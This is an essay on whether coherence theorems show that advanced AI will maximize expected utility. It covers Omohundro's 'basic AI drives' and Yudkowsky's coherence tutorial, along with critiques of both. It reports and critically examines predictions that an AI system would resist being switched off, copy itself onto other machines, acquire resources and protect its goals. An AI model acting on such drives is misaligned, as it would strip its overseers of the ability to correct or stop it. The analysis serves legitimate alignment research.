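# Do coherence theorems show that advanced AI will be goal-directed?

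## Expected utility, money pumps and the argument in dispute

A coherence argument shows that an agent whose preferences or beliefs do not fit together would willingly accept a series of trades or bets that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Philosophers and economists have used such arguments since the 1920s, mostly to defend expected utility theory, the orthodox theory of rational choice under uncertainty.

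Since about 2007, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have used coherence theorems to predict how advanced AI will behave. They reason that a sufficiently capable AI system will not throw away things it values, so it will act as an expected-utility maximizer, and that an expected-utility maximizer will pursue goals, gather resources and resist anyone who tries to switch it off. Critics have disputed every step of this argument. Assessing the dispute requires some definitions from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, and one theorem from 1944.

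### Preferences, lotteries and utility

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a company or a program. It weakly prefers X to Y (X ≽ Y) when it ranks X at least as high as Y. It strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) when X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X, and it is indifferent between them (X ~ Y) when both X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X.

There is less agreement about what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a view popular among economists identifies preferences with choices or dispositions to choose, while most philosophers and decision theorists take them to be judgments that explain choices. Whether one of the axioms below is trivial or doubtful depends on which view is right.

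A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, the probabilities adding up to 1. A sure outcome counts as a lottery too, with all the probability in one place. A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of a lottery L is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

Utilities can be derived from a person's preferences between lotteries. Suppose a traveler ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. This ranking doesn't show whether she finds Bangkok nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. In 1926, Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, suggested measuring these differences by offering her a lottery between the best and worst options and adjusting the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and the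 middle option. If we set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, and she is indifferent when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 = 0.75.

A friend with the same ranking might be indifferent at a 1/10 chance of Cardiff, which puts Bangkok at 0.1 for him. Both then choose between Bangkok for certain and a coin flip between Cardiff and Amsterdam, which has an expected utility of 0.5 for each of them. She takes Bangkok and he takes the coin flip, although they rank the three cities identically.

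The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. If we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok moves to 4 on the traveler's scale, and none of her choices change. For the same reason, comparing her 0.75 with his 0.1 doesn't show that Bangkok would please her more than him. "Utility" here need not mean happiness or self-interest. A person who prefers giving money away to spending it on dinner has a utility function that ranks giving higher.

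### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The holiday example assumed that the traveler weighs lotteries by their expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern replaced that assumption with conditions on the preference relation itself. Write pX + (1−p)Z for the lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. In one standard form, the four axioms are:

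- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. For all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: weak preferences chain together. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a strict preference, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was. If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z, for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
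- Continuity: no option is so good or so bad that it swamps every probability. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z.

The VNM theorem, as the literature abbreviates it, is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y).

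The function u is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, so any other function whose expected value represents the same preferences has the form a·u + b, where a is positive.

Every axiom is open to dispute as a standard for people. Completeness holds automatically if preferences are just choices, since an agent has to choose one option or the other, but it is a substantive requirement if preferences are judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case where that requirement seems excessive: a rational person would have to be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Continuity seems wrong to anyone who would refuse to risk death for ten dollars, however small the risk, although the same person would probably cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which also carries a small risk of death.

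The best-known counterexample is to Independence, and the French economist Maurice Allais published it in 1953. In one version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. Many people prefer $2,400 whatever the ticket to a lottery that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. But if tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under both options, many of the same people switch to the chance of $2,500. Independence forbids the switch because the two options pay the same as each other on tickets 35 to 100, both before and after the change.

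Because the theorem is an "if and only if" statement, an agent that violates even one axiom has preferences that don't maximize the expected value of any utility function. So anyone who wants to conclude that advanced AI will maximize expected utility has to show that it will satisfy all four axioms.

The theorem is a representation result, which means it states the conditions under which some utility function describes an agent's preferences. It includes nothing about trades, losses, opponents or intelligence, and it gives no reason why an agent's preferences should satisfy the axioms. It also doesn't imply that the agent computes anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, several philosophers have objected that an agent can fit a description in terms of probabilities and utilities without having probabilities and utilities.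 The same preferences also fit descriptions in which the agent holds improper degrees of belief and fails to maximize expected utility, so it takes a further argument to show that the expected-utility description is the right one.

### A money pump in pennies

A separate family of arguments links the axioms to self-defeating behavior. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) describes a pizza customer who prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No assignment of numbers to the toppings fits these circular preferences, because each number would have to be larger than itself.

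He is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza. The seller offers to swap it for pineapple for a penny, and he pays because he prefers pineapple. The seller then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and the onion for mushroom, both for free, and he accepts each time. He now has the mushroom slice he started with and one penny less. If each of his preferences is worth at least a penny to him, the seller can charge for every swap and take three cents per cycle until his money runs out or his preferences change. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences.

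The customer lost his penny because he had no ranking of the three toppings. Any of the six strict rankings would have prevented the loss, so the pump is not evidence about which topping tastes best.

The simple money pump fails against an agent who knows all the offers in advance, as the philosopher Johan Gustafsson concedes in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defense of the method. Such a customer can reason backward from the last offer, where he foresees that he would swap onion for mushroom. Accepting onion would therefore mean ending up with mushroom. He prefers pineapple to mushroom, so he refuses the onion and ends up a penny poorer, with a slice he wanted more than the original.

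Gustafsson then rearranges the offers so that foresight doesn't help. In a pizza version of his example, the customer holds a mushroom slice, and the seller announces three offers, which he will make in order until the customer accepts one. The first is to pay a penny and keep the mushroom, the second is to swap it for onion for free, and the third is to swap it for pineapple for free. If the customer reaches the third offer, he will accept it, since he prefers pineapple to mushroom. At the second offer he is therefore choosing between onion and pineapple, and he takes onion. At the first offer he is choosing between mushroom less a penny and onion. He prefers mushroom to onion by more than a penny, so he pays. He knew all the offers in advance, yet he paid for a slice he could have kept for free by refusing all three.

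Money pumps depend on two assumptions. The first is that only the options still ahead of the agent bear on its choice, not the offers it has already refused. An agent that can adopt a plan at the start and stick to it, even against its later preferences, could refuse all three offers. Gustafsson rejects this escape, but money pumps work only if it is ruled out. The second assumption concerns what counts as the same outcome. The customer could object that "mushroom less a penny, when I could have had mushroom for free" is a different and worse outcome than plain "mushroom less a penny". Gustafsson answers that if agents may redescribe outcomes without limit, every sequence of choices counts as consistent and the axioms forbid nothing. He therefore treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them.

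Circular preferences are easy to exploit with a money pump. Gustafsson claims that there are compelling money-pump arguments for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, but only "almost a money-pump argument" for Continuity. His conclusion is about what rationality requires, so using it to predict how machines will behave requires the further claim that capable machines will meet those requirements.

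### A Dutch book on one coin

A Dutch book is the equivalent of a money pump for beliefs rather than preferences. It is a set of bets that are each acceptable given the agent's degrees of belief, but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. It considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 on tails. If it buys both tickets from a bookmaker, it spends $1.30 and gets back $1 whichever way the coin lands, so it loses 30 cents.

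An agent whose degrees of belief sum to less than 1 can also be made to lose money, this time by selling tickets instead of buying them. If it gives 40% to heads and 50% to tails, it will sell both tickets for a total of 90 cents and then owe a dollar however the coin lands. Only degrees of belief that sum to exactly 1 protect the agent from a sure loss both when it buys and when it sells.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, whenever an agent's betting odds violate the axioms of probability, someone can assemble a set of bets at those odds that guarantees the agent a loss. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no such set exists if the agent's odds obey the axioms, given restrictions that include a finite number of bets. Without the converse, the threat of a guaranteed loss would be a poor reason to make one's odds obey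 the axioms, since odds that obeyed them might carry the same threat.

However, an agent with incoherent beliefs loses money only if it agrees to bet and meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit it. The philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that the same agent would make a guaranteed profit if someone let it take the opposite side of each bet. Dutch books also concern only beliefs, so the pizza customer could have coherent probabilities and still pay to end up where they started.

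### Dominated strategies

The customer and the bettor both made the mistake of following a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about and better in none. The customer would have done better to keep the original slice, and the bettor to buy no tickets. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) compares strategies across situations instead. A strategy is dominated in this sense if some other strategy never does worse and certainly does better in at least one situation.

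Whether a strategy is dominated depends on the agent's own preferences. Someone who burns money for the pleasure of watching it burn is not following a dominated strategy. The pizza customer is, because he wanted his penny and gave it up for nothing he wanted. The concept therefore doesn't apply to a thing without preferences. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a reference page from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, accordingly limits coherence arguments to entities with preferences that their own choices might thwart.

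### The argument in four steps

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a goal-directed agent as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. The participants in the dispute share no formal definition and use the term in its everyday sense. A goal-directed system behaves similarly across varied situations and acquires resources that serve its goals. A system that twitches on the floor is not goal-directed, and neither is one that always chooses the option labeled "A".

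With that, the argument runs:

1. Agents that are not expected-utility maximizers are liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Advanced AI will avoid dominated strategies.
3. So advanced AI will be an expected-utility maximizer.
4. So advanced AI will be goal-directed, with subgoals such as gaining resources and resisting shutdown.

The mathematics is supposed to support step 1. The VNM theorem is not enough on its own, because it does not involve dominated strategies. Money pumps for all four axioms would provide the missing support, if they work. Yudkowsky instead relies on the complete class theorem, a result about decision rules by the statistician Abraham Wald.

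Between steps 1 and 2, the argument makes an easily missed shift from possible offers to actual ones. In step 1, "liable" means that some possible sequence of offers could be used to exploit the agent. Step 2 is plausible when it concerns the situations an AI system will actually meet, and in most of those nobody offers a series of trades designed to exploit it. But step 3 follows only if step 2 covers every sequence that anyone could devise, which is a much stronger prediction.

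The word "maximizer" has a similar problem. The first two steps could show at most that an agent's preferences fit some utility function. But "maximizer" suggests a machine that has a target in mind and works toward it, which makes step 4 sound natural.

Critics object to different steps of the argument. Against step 1, they reply that no such theorem exists, and that the results usually cited for it either don't concern dominated strategies or cover only part of what the step needs. A related objection is that an agent can violate Completeness and still avoid money pumps. Such an agent has preferential gaps, which are pairs of options between which it has no preference, even after one of them improves slightly. The philosopher Adam Bales disputes step 2 as well. According to Riley Harris's summary of his paper, Bales also denies that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility,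 and that knowing an agent maximizes expected utility is enough to predict its behavior.

Shah disputes the move from step 3 to step 4, arguing that any behavior, even twitching, maximizes some utility function. How much this objection weakens step 4 depends partly on whether the agent's utility function covers only outcomes or whole histories of what it observed and did. Grace accepts that step 4 does not follow logically but defends a weaker version, in which incoherence makes an agent worse off and so creates pressure of unknown strength toward goal-directed behavior.

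## Omohundro's derivation of utility maximization, 2007–2008

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro was among the first to use expected utility theory to predict how advanced AI would behave. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that AI systems able to redesign themselves would converge on the kind of agent that von Neumann and Morgenstern had described. He posted a sequel, *The Basic AI Drives*, in November 2007 and published it in February 2008. It opens with a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers take special care, he writes, the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He attributes this behavior to "the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems" rather than to explicit programming.

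In these papers, Omohundro argues both that advanced AI will maximize expected utility and that a system pursuing almost any goal will protect itself and gather resources. The first argument has serious gaps, but most of the predictions about self-protection and resources don't depend on it.

### Vulnerabilities instead of axioms

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), a spoken version of the first paper, Omohundro concedes that it is hard to argue that an AI system that evolved in some complicated way must obey the usual axioms. He thinks it is a much stronger argument to show that disobeying them leaves the system worse off, so he rebuilt the theory around what he calls vulnerabilities. Everything a system does requires space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). A vulnerability is anything that uses up these resources without benefiting the system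 by its own standards.

Omohundro's derivation covers three kinds of choice, starting with choices whose outcomes the agent knows. Suppose an agent prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It will use up gasoline and time driving around the loop, and end up where it began. An agent without this vulnerability has no circular preferences. Omohundro infers that such an agent ranks its options in a single order, which a utility function can represent.

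Omohundro then turns to gambles with known probabilities, such as bets on a roulette wheel. He argues that if the agent's choices between gambles don't fit expected utility, a bookmaker can lead it into a sure loss. The remaining case is gambles such as horse races, where nobody knows the true probabilities. Bettors have to rely on their own degrees of belief, and he uses Dutch books to argue that these must behave like probabilities.

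In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), Omohundro states as a theorem that an agent that does not behave as if it maximizes expected utility is vulnerable to losing resources for no benefit. He credits the theorem to von Neumann, Anscombe and Aumann. But their theorems start from axioms, so the vulnerability version needs a separate proof that an agent without vulnerabilities satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

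### No circle and no ranking

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argues that no theorem of this kind exists, objects that Omohundro's paper ignores Completeness and so treats a lack of cycles as if it were a full ordering.

The three cities are enough to show the error. Suppose an agent prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto but has no preference between Berkeley and either of them. It has only one strict preference, so it can't have a circle of them. But no utility function fits its preferences, because the function would have to assign San Francisco a higher number than Palo Alto while assigning Berkeley the same number as both.

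The absence of cycles doesn't guarantee Transitivity either. An agent could prefer Berkeley to San Francisco and San Francisco to Palo Alto, yet have no preference between Berkeley and Palo Alto. It would stop driving once it reached Berkeley.

The agent with the gap around Berkeley can still end up worse off. If someone offers it a free ride from San Francisco to Berkeley and then another to Palo Alto, it might accept both, even though it likes Palo Alto less than San Francisco. But its preferences don't require it to accept either ride, whereas the driver in Omohundro's example has a reason to make every trip.

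Omohundro addressed Completeness in a November 2007 talk. He acknowledged that the theorem requires the agent to be able to compare all possible outcomes, but called this reasonable because the system may face a choice between any two of them: "It has to make a choice!"

The agent does have to choose, but that doesn't give it a ranking. Suppose it picks between Berkeley and San Francisco by flipping a coin. If it is indifferent, adding a free lunch in San Francisco should make it choose San Francisco. If it still flips the coin, it has a preferential gap, although it has made a choice every time. So the need to choose doesn't rule out incomplete preferences, even if preferences are defined as dispositions to choose.

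### What Green proved

Omohundro presents his argument for gambles with known probabilities as a simpler variant of one by the economist Jerry Green. In *"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, Green (1987) asked whether an outsider could profit from a person whose preferences violate Independence. The outsider knows the person's preferences and can resolve a lottery in stages. Between stages, he can offer to exchange the rest of the lottery for something the person prefers.

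The Allais preferences show how such a scheme works. A woman holds a lottery that pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 out of 100 and nothing on the rest. Like many people, she would rather have one that pays $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and nothing otherwise, and she pays the outsider a dollar to switch. He draws a ticket and tells her only whether it is one of the first 34. If it isn't, she has lost her dollar and wins nothing. If it is, she has 33 chances in 34 of winning $2,500. Suppose she would now rather have $2,400 for certain, so she pays another dollar to switch back. Whatever the ticket, she is a dollar or two worse off than if she had never switched.

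Green proves that whenever a person's preferences violate Independence, there is some starting lottery from which an outsider who can observe the outcome can extract money without risking any of his own. If the preferences satisfy Independence, no such scheme exists.

But Green assumes Completeness, Transitivity and Continuity before the outsider makes his first offer. He assigns a number V to every lottery, so that the person prefers lotteries with higher numbers, and he assumes that V is continuous. Because numbers are ordered, the person can compare any two lotteries, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. So Thornley is right that Omohundro can't get these axioms from Green's proof.

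Even for Independence, the result is weaker than Omohundro needs, because it applies only if the agent starts out holding a gamble. If she starts with a fixed sum of money, she can violate Independence without risking ending up with a clearly worse prospect, as long as she never prefers a mixture of two lotteries to each lottery on its own. Green therefore says he offers "only a qualified bolstering" of the case for Independence.

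His victim also doesn't look ahead. Green counts a series of exchanges as acceptable if each one is acceptable on its own. But the woman with the lottery ticket could foresee that she would pay to switch back, and so refuse the first offer. Omohundro's self-improving systems should be especially good at this kind of foresight. Gustafsson's later money pumps for Independence are meant to work against agents that look ahead, but they also assume Completeness.

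Thornley also objects, correctly, that Omohundro ignores Continuity, and this omission makes Omohundro's conclusion false as stated. A chess machine could always prefer a higher chance of winning, however slight the difference, and consider its electricity bill only to break ties. It would prefer a certain win with a small bill to a certain win with a large bill, and prefer both to a certain loss. But any gamble between the cheap win and the loss carries some risk of losing, so the machine would rank the expensive win above every such gamble. That violates Continuity, so no utility function represents the machine's preferences by expected value. Yet the machine has no vulnerabilities. It would spend a fortune on electricity for a tiny improvement in its chances, but it prefers that improvement to the money.

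This counterexample should do little to reassure anyone worried about the chess robot, because the machine is as single-minded as an expected-utility maximizer. The argument's gap concerning Completeness is more important, because an agent with a preferential gap between two outcomes has no reason to spend resources to get one rather than the other, even if someone slightly improves one of them.

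### Would a system make itself rational?

A valid derivation would show only that some agents can lose resources for nothing. Omohundro also needs a reason to think that advanced AI systems will not remain vulnerable in this way. His reason is that a self-improving system can look for such weaknesses in its own design before it meets the situations that expose them. He therefore expects it to remove as many as it can, whether it began as a neural network, an evolutionary algorithm or a theorem prover. He contrasts this with evolution, using the example of a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Evolution would have corrected this behavior only if the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers. In the November talk, he adds that representing preferences as a utility function takes few resources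 and eliminates circular preferences, so he expects a self-improving system to adopt one.

This is plausible for a system that keeps wasting resources by driving in circles, but much less plausible for one with a preferential gap. If such a system refuses any trade that would leave it with something worse than an option it has already turned down, it wastes nothing, and reviewing its design will reveal no loss to prevent.

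Omohundro says that a rational system weighs the drawbacks of a change against the chance that it will help. It might not be worth fixing a weakness that only an ingenious bookmaker could exploit if the system expects never to meet one. He accepts that a computer with limited resources cannot be fully rational, and calls approximating full rationality "the central practical question". The pressure he describes would then make a system about as consistent as is useful in its circumstances, which could fall well short of satisfying four axioms over every possible lottery.

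The argument also assumes that the system reviews its design to meet its goals better, which means it already has goals and makes plans to achieve them. A system without goals would have no reason to start such a review.

### The drives and what they depend on

The 2007 paper lists four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. The 2008 paper also covers self-improvement, becoming rational, and protecting the utility function and the machinery that measures utility. Omohundro calls them drives because they are tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

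| Drive | Why a system would have it | What the argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The same resources achieve more of the goal | A goal and planning; the exact rule for dividing resources also needs a common scale of value |
| Self-preservation | A chess machine that is off wins no games | A goal and planning |
| Resource acquisition | More matter and energy help with almost any goal | A goal and planning |
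| Creativity | New methods may serve the goal better | A goal and planning |
| Self-improvement | A better design helps from then on | A goal, planning and the ability to change its own design |
| Becoming rational | Consistent preferences prevent waste | The utility theorem |
| Protecting the utility function | A successor with other goals would neglect the present ones | Planning, with the future judged by present goals |
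| Protecting the measurement of utility | A corrupted score no longer tracks success | A goal about the world, not about the score |

The theorem contributes little to Omohundro's argument for self-preservation. His chess machine values the total number of games it will win, and if someone turns it off, it wins no more. A machine with incomplete preferences might be unable to rank a brilliant win in an obscure opening against a dull win in a famous one, but it could still work out that it would get neither if it were turned off.

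How hard the machine would resist being switched off depends on its goal. Omohundro says it will do everything in its power to stay on, which follows if its only goal is to win as many future games as possible. A machine that wanted only to win its current game would have no reason to object to being switched off afterward. The machine's desire for resources also depends on its goal. "You're building a chess machine, and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship," Omohundro says, because most resources are in space. He suggests goals with built-in limits on resource use as a possible remedy, though he expects the pressure to acquire more to remain. No coherence theorem determines whether a system's goals will be open-ended or limited.

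Efficiency is a mixed case. Any planner has a reason not to leave useful memory idle, but Omohundro also derives a "Resource Balance Principle" for dividing resources among the parts of a system. Suppose two programs share S units of memory. If one gets s units, it takes time T₁(s) to run, and the other takes T₂(S − s). The total is smallest where

T₁′(s) = T₂′(S − s),

that is, where an extra unit of memory would speed up both programs equally. If it would help one of them more, moving memory to that program would reduce the total. Omohundro applies the same reasoning to every part of a machine, and to the sizes of hearts and lungs. The principle works when all the gains can go on one scale, such as running time. An agent with no exchange rate between its aims may have no single best division.

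To explain why a system would protect its utility function, Omohundro compares it to a person deciding whether to try crack cocaine. The person might be blissful afterward, but refuses because they judge that future by their present values. The reasoning applies to any goal, whether or not a utility function represents it, as long as the system judges the future by its current goals. A system that judged each future by the goals it would have then might switch to goals that are easier to satisfy.

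The drive to protect one's goals can conflict with the drive to become rational. A system with circular preferences has to give up at least one of them to become consistent, but its reason for protecting its goals is also a reason to keep them all. Omohundro avoids the conflict by applying the protection argument to systems that are already rational, but he doesn't explain how an inconsistent system would decide which preferences to drop.

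If the derivation fails, only the drive to become a full expected-utility maximizer loses its main support. A capable system that plans toward a long-term goal still has reasons to stay on, gather resources and keep its goal, a thesis that the philosopher Nick Bostrom later called instrumental convergence. But Omohundro claimed that the drives would appear in advanced systems "of any design", and the derivation was supposed to justify that claim by showing that every design leads to the same kind of agent. Without the derivation, anyone who expects a particular AI system to resist shutdown has to show separately that the system has long-term goals and makes plans to achieve them.

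## Yudkowsky's "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities"

Ten years after Omohundro's first paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a tutorial on the same idea, that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes things it wants. He wrote it for Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. According to *Coherence Arguments*, an index of posts on the online forum LessWrong, he posted it there on May 12, 2019, five months after Shah published his objection. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales cites the LessWrong version and Omohundro's papers as inspirations for the argument he examines.

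Yudkowsky starts by asking why an AI would care which theory of choice is popular in textbooks. He answers with examples in which an agent that wastes nothing behaves as if it had utilities and probabilities. The first example, about circular pizza preferences, shows only that an agent must rank its options consistently. The later ones are meant to derive numerical utilities and probabilities.

### A price on lives

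In an experiment published in 2000, psychologists asked people about Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Most were angry with him for even considering the question. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100 million and a list of options. The liver would save one life, a $100,000 dialysis machine would save three, and $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses would save an expected 100.

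Yudkowsky assumes that Robert wants only to save as many lives as possible, counts every life equally and doesn't care about money. If Robert bought the liver and turned down the dialysis machine, doing the reverse would save two more lives and cost $900,000 less. To rule out such improvements, he has to spend as if a life had a consistent price. He might, for example, accept every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuse every option that costs more.

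The price comes from Robert's wish to save lives and the limits of his budget, not from any view about what a life is worth in dollars. He may never have thought of the number, and more than one number may fit his choices. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life and refuses everything above $600,000, and nothing on the list falls in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

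Yudkowsky concedes that large options complicate the result. Robert can't buy a program that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million, although it costs only $2,000 per life. If he has $4 million left, he may have to spend it on saving 8 lives because he can't afford a $5 million program that saves 15. Yudkowsky thinks Robert would still be buying the best options he can afford, but this isn't always true. Suppose Robert has $10 million left. One program costs $6 million and saves 13 lives, and two others cost $5 million each and save 10 lives each. He saves the most lives by funding the two smaller programs, at $500,000 per life, and refusing the larger one, at about $460,000 per life. No single price per life fits those choices, although he has wasted nothing. The result is a good approximation only when each option is small compared with the budget.

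The example also assumes that the agent already has a utility function, which is the number of lives saved. An agent that wants to save as many lives as possible can rank any two outcomes by counting survivors. Yudkowsky derives only how such an agent will value money.

### Apples for oranges

Deriving a utility function is harder when someone wants several things and has no common measure for them. Suppose Robert moves $100,000 from a program that would save eight old people to one that would save two children. This isn't a mistake if he values one child's life as much as the lives of five old people. But if he then twice gives up saving a child to save two old people, he saves four old people in total, when leaving the money where it was would have saved eight.

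Yudkowsky makes the same point with fruit. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is three fewer apples than she would have had without trading.

The argument assumes only that Alice wants more of each fruit. Her first trade makes sense if an orange is worth at least four apples to her, but the next one makes sense only if an orange is worth at most two. Yudkowsky claims that, for any number of fruits, if no set of relative values fits someone's trades, that person could have rearranged the trades to get more of some fruit and no less of any other. When a set of relative values does fit, it explains the person's choices. For example, someone who values an orange at 2 apples, a plum at 0.5 and a strawberry at 0.1 will give 4 strawberries for a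 plum, but won't give 40 strawberries for an orange and an apple. Yudkowsky then replaces the apple with an abstract unit, which he calls a utilon.

This supports numerical utilities better than the hospital example does, because Alice starts without a common measure. But the rates describe only the trades she makes together. If the seller had stopped after his first offer, she would have had 3 oranges and no apples, which isn't worse than her starting position in every respect.

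Alice also doesn't need a fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges to avoid waste. Suppose she has no preference between keeping an apple and trading it for 2 oranges, or between keeping an orange and trading it for 2 apples. If both offers are open, accepting both would leave her with one more apple and one more orange, so refusing both would be wasteful. She can accept both for that reason, without deciding how many apples an orange is worth. If only one offer is open, she can refuse it without missing anything she prefers.

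### Weights for uncertain outcomes

Yudkowsky then considers a gamble that takes one apple and returns an orange if a coin lands heads or 3 plums if it lands tails. At the rates above, the orange is worth 2 apples and the 3 plums are worth 1.5, so refusing the gamble is a dominated strategy whatever the odds. With a weight of one half on each side, the gamble is worth 0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · 1.5 = 1.75 apples.

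Most gambles can turn out worse than refusing them, so the agent needs some way to weigh the good outcomes against the bad ones. Yudkowsky assumes that the agent multiplies its utilities by some set of weights, and he works out what rules those weights have to follow. He says that someone ought to prove that an agent must use such weights to avoid dominated strategies, but he doesn't prove it himself.

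One rule is that the weights of all possible outcomes must add up to 1. Yudkowsky supports it with the Dutch book on a coin, using fruit instead of money. An agent whose weights add up to 1.3 will give up a whole apple for a guaranteed 0.8 of an apple. He prefers this version because people reasonably object to the money version that no sensible bookmaker buys and sells bets at the same price. The fruit version requires only an agent that wants more apples.

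He also derives the rule for conditional probability, using three tickets on two events, Q and R:

- The first costs $0.60 and pays $1 if Q happens.
- The second costs $0.70 and pays $1 if R happens, but the seller refunds the price if Q doesn't happen.
- The third costs $0.20 and pays $1 if both happen.

If an agent will buy or sell at these prices, an opponent can sell it ten of each of the first two tickets and buy ten of the third. The opponent makes $4 if Q doesn't happen and $1 if it does, whether or not R happens. To prevent this, the agent has to price the third ticket at $0.60 · 0.70 = $0.42, as the rule P(Q and R) = P(Q) · P(R given Q) requires.

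The last gamble is a version of the Allais case. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Yudkowsky takes two cents from such a person with Green's switch-and-switch-back scheme, and it fails in the same way against someone who looks ahead. He says that people who want to be consistent should ask whether the next $4 million would improve their lives at least one-ninth as much as the first million. If it would, they should take the chance of $5 million in both cases.

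Yudkowsky also considers someone who chooses the certain million because she values the feeling of certainty. He accepts that she may value this feeling and that doing so doesn't fit expected utility theory, but he insists that departing from the theory always amounts to a dominated strategy. That is true of the person who pays to flip the switch twice, but not of someone who makes a single choice and gives up a chance of more money for a feeling she wants. She may be making a bad bargain, as he suspects, but she gets something she values in return.

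In a footnote to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky describes these examples as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". As far as he understands it, the real proof that agents need expected utility is Wald's complete class theorem, which he admits he can't reduce to a simple demonstration.

### Why a powerful agent would look coherent

Yudkowsky stresses that none of these examples settles what an agent should value, including whether it should value its own happiness more than anyone else's.

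He adds that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute because there are too many possibilities to consider, so a powerful AI might go in circles without noticing. But he reasons that if a circle is too subtle for the AI to detect, people won't detect it either, so they may as well think of the AI as coherent.

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* uses this reasoning to argue that people should not expect to be able to predict any large inconsistency in a highly optimized agent. An agent that pays for taxi rides around Omohundro's loop of cities doesn't need a theory of rationality to notice the missing money. Its programmers might notice too, or a training process that rewards better results might remove the behavior without anyone noticing. If people can predict an inconsistency in advance, the agent can also find it with little effort, and if the inconsistency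 wastes enough resources for people to care, fixing it is worth the agent's effort.

This prediction allows for inconsistencies. Suppose someone asks an agent how likely a mathematical theorem is to be true, and then how likely the theorem and a certain lemma are to both be true. If the lemma helps prove the theorem, thinking about it may make the agent more confident and lead it to give the pair a higher probability than it first gave the theorem alone. This breaks the laws of probability, but the agent could have avoided it only by thinking of the lemma sooner.

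Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* uses chess as an analogy. If a strong chess program makes a move that looks like a blunder, ordinary players should assume they have overlooked something. Similarly, if someone predicts that a machine built to make paperclips will follow a certain plan, and we can think of one that would make more paperclips, we should doubt the prediction. But both inferences depend on knowing the system's goals. Someone who didn't know the aim of chess couldn't tell a blunder from a sacrifice, so if we don't know an AI system's goals, our failure to spot its mistakes is weak evidence that it is coherent.

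The prediction also applies only to agents that have been sufficiently optimized. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* gives two reasons to expect this of any AI powerful enough to matter. Any practical way of producing such an agent probably involves strong and general optimization, and the agent would probably go on to optimize itself. Both reasons would have to fail for a powerful agent to be an exception, which might happen if developers applied large amounts of computing power to a fixed set of known algorithms and then prevented the system from modifying itself or building other agents.

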